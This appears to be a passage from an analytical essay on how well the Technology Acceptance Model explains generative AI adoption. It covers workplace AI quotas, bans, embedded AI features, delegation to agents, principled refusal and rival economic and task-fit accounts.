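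Gottfried and colleagues report that people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than those who have heard a little to expect it to benefit society (20% against 13%). The same pattern does not appear between the youngest and oldest adults. Young adults are the most likely to have heard a lot about AI (61%, compared with 36% of the oldest group), but only 14% of them expect a benefit, about the same as the 15% in the oldest group.

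Similarly, richer groups are both more positive about AI and more likely to use it, but this doesn't prove that the positive people within each income group are the ones using it. Richer people might use AI more because they're more likely to have office jobs where it is common, whatever they think of it.

### Workers who do the same tasks

TAM should be most helpful in explaining why people with similar work differ in their use of AI, and they differ a lot. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a US government database, and asked which ones they performed and which they regularly used AI for. In only 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use AI. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks have a usage rate that high, and none has a rate above 70%. Preparing research reports is one of the tasks with the most AI use, yet about 39%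 of the people who do it don't use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues then tested how well different facts predict whether a worker uses AI for a given task.

| Facts used in the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The task | 11% |
| The task and the worker's age, education, race and sex | 13% |
| The task and who the worker is | 44% |

The last row adds a separate term for each worker to the regression, which captures that person's general tendency to use AI across tasks. These terms added about 33 percentage points to the explained variation, while demographics added less than two.

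A group gap can look large and still say little about individuals. In the Northeastern survey, 38% of working men and 27% of working women said AI saves them time. With equal numbers of each, the share of the variation between workers that sex explains is:

0.055² / (0.325 × 0.675) ≈ 0.014

Here 0.055 is each group's distance from the average of 0.325. A gap of 11 points therefore explains about 1.4% of the variation. That gap may matter a good deal to a government worried about inequality, but knowing a colleague's sex hardly helps in guessing whether they benefit from AI.

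A typical TAM survey can explain at most the 33 points, because it gives each person one usefulness score, which can only help to explain tendencies that are the same across all of that person's tasks. Employer rules, paid accounts and computer skills can also be constant for one worker, so they, rather than beliefs, may explain some of the 33 points. The remaining 56% of the variation comes from random error and differences between one person's tasks.

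Bick and colleagues didn't measure beliefs. They propose that a worker uses AI for a task when:

gain from AI ≥ task barrier + personal barrier + other barriers

Weighing the actual gain from AI against a personal barrier to using it resembles TAM's balance of usefulness and effort, except that TAM considers perceived usefulness. On this account, experience lowers the barrier because someone who has learned to use AI for one task needs less effort to try it on the next. Among current users, those who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, in jobs with an average of 4.7 tasks. But this difference may arise because early users are keener on AI.

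A cleverer test compares workers who share one task but differ in their others. Two workers in the same broad occupation might both answer tenants' letters, while one also prepares research reports, for which 61% of workers use AI, and the other records repairs, for which nobody in the survey did. If the report writer is more likely to use AI for letters as well, the habit has probably carried over from the reports. From such comparisons, Bick and colleagues estimated that using AI for all of one's other tasks, rather than none, raises the chance of using it for the remaining task by about 55 percentage points. The estimate assumes that people don't end up with particular tasks because they like AI. That assumption would fail if, for example, AI enthusiasts volunteered to write the reports.

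This result is compatible with TAM, since practice could make AI seem easier or more useful. Experience could also affect adoption without changing either belief, for instance through habit. If researchers added Davis's questions to such a survey, they could check how much of the 33 points the answers account for. They would need to ask them before people start using AI, since use also changes beliefs.

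### Students who had access but used little of it

Asking only whether people use AI doesn't measure how much of it they use. *Accessible, but Not Adopted* (Kim, 2026) reports on 61 interviews, 55 of them with low-income students in Boston and New York who were the first in their families to attend college. Despite the paper's title, the vast majority already used chatbots, mostly to explain course material, help with homework or review a CV. Pew's survey would count nearly all of these students as users, but almost none had gone further, for example to agents that write and run software. Some computer science students had never heard of such agents.

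Kim found five barriers to wider use, and most of them have a place in TAM or in the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT):

| Barrier | Example from the interviews | Closest part of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Low perceived value | A sociology student thought AI was for careers in technology | Perceived usefulness |
| Low confidence | A student thought users needed to understand the mathematics behind AI | Perceived ease of use |
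| No clear starting point | Students couldn't tell what made one chatbot different from another | Perceived ease of use |
| Few peers who use the tools | Students lacked the family contacts and summer camps that introduced others to AI | Social influence |
| Little time or money | A student had to leave for work and had "no time" for AI | Facilitating conditions |

Lack of time is the clearest example of a barrier outside TAM. The student who was leaving for work told Kim, "I don't have time to think about AI", and could have said the same even if they found the tools useful and easy to use. Kim argues that such pressures also make the other barriers worse, because a student with little free time has more to lose by spending an evening on a tool that may turn out to be useless.

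The interviews can't show that narrow use is more common among low-income students, since Kim spoke to only three students from other backgrounds. They also don't show what would increase use. Kim recommends showing students what AI can do in their own field, telling them which skills they actually need, teaching them step by step and reducing the time and money required, but did not test any of these. The closest evidence is the experiment in which brief training led more law students to use AI, but it did not focus on students who were short of money or contacts. A college could test Kim's advice by offering a short course on AI in sociology or nursing to a randomly chosen half of its low-income students and recording which tools each half opened over the following term.

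## Where individual choice is the wrong starting point

The students Kim interviewed could at least decide whether to open a chatbot. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) starts from that kind of decision. It assumes that a person is free to use the technology or not, that her beliefs concern one identifiable tool, that she operates the tool herself, and that her use can be measured as an amount, such as hours per week.

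All four assumptions fit the housing analyst, who has a chatbot account and no instructions. They fit less well if her manager sets a quota of prompts, if her word processor adds AI features, or if an AI agent writes to tenants while she is away.

### Employers that require AI and employers that forbid it

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied compulsory use at a large Chinese medical-device company, with access to the text of every query. In March 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

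The company then required 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a formal warning, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. In July, headquarters halved the target, although some branches kept enforcing the old one until the end of the year.

| Among employees who used the assistant that month | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
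|---|---|---|
| Submitted exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

TAM doesn't explain why so many people would stop at exactly 200. People who find the assistant useful have no reason to stop there, and those who find it useless wouldn't have a reason to use it that much. Survey answers about intention would also have been hard to interpret at this company, because an employee who thinks the assistant is worthless but wants to avoid a fine can truthfully agree that she intends to use it next month.

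Because branches lowered the target at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, and about 26 of those were repeated or off-task. The change in work-related queries was small and could have been due to chance. Salespeople's monthly sales rose by 7%. The size of that gain is uncertain because the sales figures come from only eight branches, but they suggest that more use is not always better.

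Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some other employers require staff to use a certain number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course*, reports that staff at the employment company Remote had to take an AI course or miss expectations in their performance review. The cybersecurity company Mimecast also includes AI in its reviews, but gives no credit for the amount of use or the time saved, according to Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. It ties bonuses partly to company results that an executive called "almost unachievable" without rethinking the work around AI. Mimecast employees are formally free to ignore AI,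 but doing so could hurt their reviews.

Bans don't always remove the link between usefulness and use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that banned generative AI. Some used it secretly because they didn't want to give up the productivity gain. TAM predicts their behaviour well, but a survey by their employer probably wouldn't reveal it, because they would have good reason to lie.

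Employers can also forbid AI for one task and welcome it for another. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes the head of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) includes voluntariness as a moderator of social influence, but researchers usually give a whole workplace one value for it. That doesn't describe an office where staff must use AI for reports and must not use it for e-mail.

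### AI inside other software

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries above many search results in the United States. If the housing analyst searches for the rules on rent arrears and reads the summary, she has used generative AI without deciding to, and she may not think of it as using AI. She can still decide whether to scroll past the summary and whether to trust it, but a question about her intention to use AI doesn't cover either decision.

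Survey questions tend to miss this kind of use. Respondents to the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey were asked whether they use AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which analyses the answers, notes that the question covers only tools that workers notice, not AI running in the background.

Even when workers do notice the AI, someone else has often chosen it. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), vendors have pushed generative AI as part of workplace software, and corporate IT departments have widely adopted it. Some employers encourage staff to find their own tools, while others steer them to a licensed product or build one. In the European data, the share of workers who use AI correlated at 0.86 with the share of firms that use it, across 303 combinations of industry and country. The study treats this as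 a sign that the survey question works. The correlation is also consistent with firms making much of the decision, but it could equally arise because some industries have more work that suits AI.

A researcher could apply TAM to the IT manager who buys the software, but she would be judging how useful it is for other people's work. If a housing department's IT manager turns on an AI assistant for everyone, whether an analyst there uses it may depend mostly on whether she bothers to turn it off.

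### Handing over a whole task

AI agents change what it means to operate a tool. Suppose the housing analyst tells an agent to find every tenant who is more than two months behind on rent, draft a letter to each one and send the letters on Friday. She types one instruction and the agent takes several hundred actions, so a count of her prompts would record almost no use.

In 2021, Aaron Baird and Likoebe Maruping proposed studying this kind of relationship as delegation. They argued that research on system use had treated software as a passive tool waiting for a person to act, while newer systems can start actions themselves and take responsibility for tasks with unclear requirements. Their theory therefore looks at the person and the agent as a pair. Each brings abilities and resources, preferences and a role. Three processes connect them:

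- **Appraisal.** The analyst judges whether the agent can handle the letters, and what could go wrong.
- **Distribution.** She decides which rights and responsibilities to hand over. The agent may draft letters but not send them, for example.
- **Coordination.** She monitors the work and steps in when needed, or the agent hands a difficult case back to her.

TAM's two beliefs mostly concern appraisal. They don't cover how much authority to give a tool, which may be the harder decision. The analyst could believe that an agent would be very useful and easy to instruct, but still limit it to writing drafts because a wrong letter could frighten a tenant.

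People may also judge an agent by more than its results. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* uses the term "delegation fidelity" for a user's sense that the AI stayed within the goals, limits and permissions she gave it. If the agent writes excellent letters but contacts a tenant she told it to leave alone, she could still rate it as highly useful but be less willing to delegate to it.

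Schuetz and Venkatesh (2020) made a broader version of this argument in *The Rise of Human Machines*, before ChatGPT existed. The paper is notable because Venkatesh led the work on UTAUT. They listed five assumptions in earlier research that human-like systems challenge. These concern who acts on whom, whether the system perceives its surroundings, whether people can understand how it works, whether it is reliable, and whether people know they are using it. They concluded that existing knowledge about system use applies to such systems only to a limited extent.

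How serious this is depends on the product. Someone who types a question into a chatbot can't see how it works and may get a false answer, but she knows she is using it and starts the exchange herself. An agent can also start tasks by itself. At Mimecast, for example, AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and flag "champions" to praise on team calls. An employee in one of those reports neither chose the agent nor operates it, yet it may affect her more than any tool she opens herself.

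### The same hours, different use

Suppose three people in the housing department each spend two hours a week with the chatbot. One has it check figures she worked out herself, another copies its drafts into reports, and a third asks it to explain housing law until she no longer needs to ask. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured use with a single question about hours per week, which would give all three the same score.

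Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, tried to distinguish kinds of AI use by surveying 382 students at one American university. Two of the four types were "strategic" users (34.3%), who are deliberate and evaluate what the AI gives them, and "dependent" users (4.5%), who let it take over the thinking. Students' beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how heavily they relied on it, while their AI literacy predicted which type they belonged to.

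Value and difficulty are close to TAM's usefulness and ease of use, so this partly supports the model. It also suggests a limit, because a university that persuades students that AI is useful may get more AI use without more careful use.

Strategic users scored lowest on the survey's measures of writing outcomes. Hossain attributes this to the questions, which asked what students achieve by using AI, so students who do more of the writing themselves score lower. That criticism is fair, but the outcomes were self-reported, so the study can't show that Strategic users write better either.

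Benbasat and Barki had already objected in 2007 to treating use as an amount. They wanted researchers to also study how people learn a system, adapt to it and invent new uses for it. They noted that these activities are mostly voluntary even when an employer requires people to use the system. The medical-device company could require an employee to submit 200 queries but couldn't easily make her find a good use for them.

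### Bagozzi's critique

Richard Bagozzi, one of Davis's co-authors in 1989, later became one of the model's harshest critics. *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (Bagozzi, 2007) questioned the psychological assumptions behind nearly every causal link in the model.

TAM treats intention as leading directly to use, with no steps in between. Bagozzi argued that deciding continues after someone forms an intention, because they still have to plan, deal with obstacles, resist distractions and perhaps reconsider. The housing analyst may sincerely intend to draft Wednesday's report with the chatbot, then find that the login has expired and write it by hand.

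The Technology Acceptance Model treats use as the final outcome, but people rarely want to use software for its own sake. The analyst wants to finish a report, perhaps to earn a promotion or have a quiet weekend. Bagozzi therefore started with the goal. Wanting a goal leads to an intention to pursue it, then to a desire to take a particular action, and then to an intention to take it. If the manager cancels the report, the analyst no longer intends to use the chatbot, although she still finds it just as useful.

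Bagozzi objected to the Technology Acceptance Model's assumption that believing a tool is useful motivates people to use it. A person can agree that a tool would improve her work, accept that this is a good reason to use it, and still have no desire to. In his account, the model leaves out desire, and surveys that ask only about usefulness and intention can't detect when it is absent.

The Technology Acceptance Model assumes that individuals decide alone. Even subjective norm describes one person responding to pressure from others. Bagozzi wanted to include people who adopt a group's values as their own, and groups that form a shared intention. A team of five that decides "we will keep our case notes in this system" has made a different decision from five people who each intend to use it, because the team's plan fails if two members drop out.

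Bagozzi considered the model too crude in reducing feelings to a favourable or unfavourable attitude. People also anticipate how they would feel if they succeeded or failed, and pride, guilt and anxiety can push them in different directions. Someone may expect both to enjoy finishing early and to feel like a fraud.

In TAM, a person's beliefs determine their intention. Bagozzi added self-control, by which people can examine a desire, ask whether they want to be the sort of person who acts on it, and overrule it. A student may badly want ChatGPT to write her essay and still decide not to let it.

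Bagozzi did not think adding predictors would solve these problems, and complained that UTAUT had 41 independent variables for predicting intention. But Bagozzi's alternative is hard to test with an ordinary survey, because questions about wanting to use a chatbot and intending to use it would probably overlap at least as much as questions about trust and usefulness do. The AI studies most firmly support the objection about the gap between intention and use, since the Danish workers used ChatGPT for fewer tasks than they had planned. The argument about self-control is most relevant to people who refuse AI even though they expect it to help them.

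### Finding AI useful and refusing it

Gallup found that 43% of non-users in US organizations that make AI available say they are ethically opposed to it. About as many (43%) mentioned data privacy, and 46% preferred to keep working as they do now. Privacy worries were almost as common among infrequent users (38%). Non-users differed from infrequent users in their ethical views and in how useful they thought AI was.

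At most 43% of these non-users found AI useful and refused it anyway, and the true share is probably a good deal lower. The percentages add up to more than 100, so people could give several reasons, and some of those who object on ethical grounds probably also think that AI wouldn't help them.

Other studies have similar limits. In students' written answers, Hossain identified a group of about 13% who declined AI for ethical rather than practical reasons. Among 373 Italian non-users in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 59.5% had deliberately chosen not to use chatbots, while the rest didn't know about them or couldn't use them. But that 59.5% combines people who preferred not to use chatbots with people who saw no use for them. Principled refusal is common enough to matter, but no survey here measures exactly how common it is among people who believe AI would help them.

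*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not adopting AI. Environmental harm came up 25 times, and concerns about AI companies and their practices, such as how they train models, came up 24 times. A scientist could raise either objection and still think the tools work. General mistrust came up 13 times, and some of it, such as a complaint about AI's "serious limitations", is closer to low perceived usefulness.

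*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with queer artists, most of whom never used generative AI. The artists generally disliked it, but their attitudes didn't always match their use. One comics artist liked generative AI but rarely used it, while a craft artist felt neutral about it and never used it. The researchers chose to study refusal after noticing how negative their recruits were, so the sample can't show how common such views are among artists.

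TAM does not accommodate these objections well, because they concern neither usefulness nor ease of use. The older Theory of Reasoned Action handles them better because researchers can add whichever beliefs people mention. Suppose an illustrator thinks there is a 0.9 chance that an image generator will save her time, and rates that outcome +2. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that using it will harm other artists, and rates that outcome −3. Her attitude is (0.9 × 2) + (0.8 × −3) = −0.6, so she is mildly against using it even though she is nearly certain that it would save her time.

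That calculation still assumes that she weighs one thing against the other and would change her mind if the generator became good enough. One of the scientists seems to think this way, and would use AI only "if I am desperate" because of its environmental impact. Other people may follow a rule, like someone who refuses to cheat in an exam without working out how many marks she would gain. A better tool wouldn't change their decision. Bagozzi's idea of self-control describes this kind of refusal more naturally than a calculation does. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by asking people whether they would still refuse if the tool were twice as good, though people may not know.

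### What rival accounts predict

Three other approaches start from the same beliefs or something close to them, and then add what TAM leaves out.

| Account | What it adds | A prediction that TAM doesn't make |
|---|---|---|
| UTAUT | Access and support (facilitating conditions) | Use rises once the department approves the chatbot, even if nobody's beliefs or intentions change |
| Task–technology fit | How well the tool suits each task | The analyst uses it for prose but not for arrears figures, and heavy use on unsuitable tasks makes her work worse |
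| Economic account | The costs of learning, checking and being seen to use AI, plus any penalty for not using it | Use stops at a quota, and people hide it where others disapprove |

Manager support is associated with more frequent AI use, as UTAUT would predict. In organizations that had adopted AI, Gallup found that 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports AI used it frequently, compared with 44% of the others. But as with the Danish figures on encouragement, managers may support AI most where it is most useful. It is also unclear whether manager support counts as a facilitating condition or as social influence, which UTAUT treats separately.

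A lack of facilitating conditions is also only one of the barriers people report. For *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles*, Yang, Öge and colleagues (2026) asked 272 staff at one British university to choose their three main barriers. Academics outside science and engineering mostly chose ethical and cultural ones, especially concerns about academic integrity. Science and engineering staff and professional services staff emphasised institutional ones more, such as policy and infrastructure. Better access might help an administrator who lacks an approved tool, but it wouldn't address a historian's concern that AI undermines the essay. The respondents were volunteers, so the pattern may differ among staff who care less about the subject.

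Task–technology fit explains why one person uses AI for some tasks but not others, which a single usefulness score can't. Bick and colleagues' data support the general idea, although the task alone explained only a small part of the variation in AI use.

Yang, Yang and colleagues surveyed 336 people and used workload as a measure of task–technology fit. Usefulness had the strongest path to weekly hours of AI use (0.326), followed by confidence in using AI (0.223) and workload (0.109). But the workload questions asked how overburdened people were and how complex their tasks were, not whether AI suited those tasks. An overworked bricklayer would score highly even if AI were no help in laying bricks. The weak path from workload is therefore little evidence about the effect of task–technology fit.

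An economist would start with what a person gains and loses:

Net gain per report = time saved − checking − (learning ÷ number of reports) − social cost

Suppose the chatbot saves the housing analyst 90 minutes of writing per report, checking takes 60 minutes, and learning to use it well takes four hours. If she writes six reports a year, the learning time comes to 40 minutes per report in the first year. Her net gain is 90 − 60 − 40 = −10 minutes per report, so she doesn't use it. A colleague who writes 24 reports gains 90 − 60 − 10 = 20 minutes per report and starts using it. They could make these different choices even if they agreed completely about how useful the chatbot is for a single report and how hard it is to learn.

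The social penalty for using AI can be large. Tangermann describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but weren't judging the quality of the work. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. If the colleague with 24 reports would give up 30 minutes per report to keep her manager's trust, her gain of 20 minutes from using AI becomes a loss of 10. If her manager can't tell that she used AI, she doesn't mention it and keeps the 20 minutes.

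This account also fits the medical-device company. A fine for missing the target gives employees a reason to submit queries up to the 200th, but no reason to submit more unless they help with the work. The account therefore predicts the cluster at exactly 200, which TAM does not. It doesn't explain why about four in ten employees had still never used the assistant after three months of the mandate, unless those employees expected little enforcement or valued their time at more than the fine.

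The weakness of the economic account is that it can make any choice look rational by assuming large enough drawbacks to the alternative. An economist could say that the illustrator who refuses image generators on principle sees a very large moral drawback in using them, but that only renames her refusal. The account can predict behaviour when researchers measure the drawbacks first, for example by timing how long people spend checking AI output or varying whether a manager can see that someone used AI.

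### Why keep a short model

The quota, the built-in search summary and the agent that writes reports on employees all fall outside the direct, voluntary use that Davis built the model to explain. Researchers shouldn't stretch the model to cover them, but these examples don't show that it is wrong about direct, voluntary use, which is still common. Most people who use ChatGPT at home do so by choice, and the 14.8% of employees who tried the medical-device company's assistant before the mandate had made the kind of choice that TAM describes.

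A short model is also quicker to use and easier to prove wrong. Twelve questions about two beliefs fit into almost any survey. A questionnaire that also covered goals, desires, emotions, group norms, task fit and five kinds of cost would take far longer, and many of its scales would be hard to tell apart.

Principled refusal is the exception to this defence, because someone who freely declines a useful tool is making a choice within TAM's scope. The model leaves out a belief that matters to this choice, as Davis allowed that it might.

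The larger accounts can still include Davis's two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Benbasat and Barki, who criticized Davis's model, suggested treating both as causes of attitude within the Theory of Planned Behavior. In the economic account, usefulness is roughly the expected gain, and ease of use covers the expected effort of learning and operating the tool. In Baird and Maruping's theory, both beliefs can inform a person's appraisal of an agent before she decides how much to delegate to it.

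The beliefs may be worth measuring even where use is compulsory, if researchers change the outcome they try to predict. Total queries at the medical-device company mostly reflected the target. Work-related queries hardly changed when the target fell, which suggests that employees had more control over them, and perceived usefulness might predict them quite well. Gong and colleagues could not test this because they had the text of every query but no survey of beliefs. Most TAM studies include such a survey but lack data on queries.
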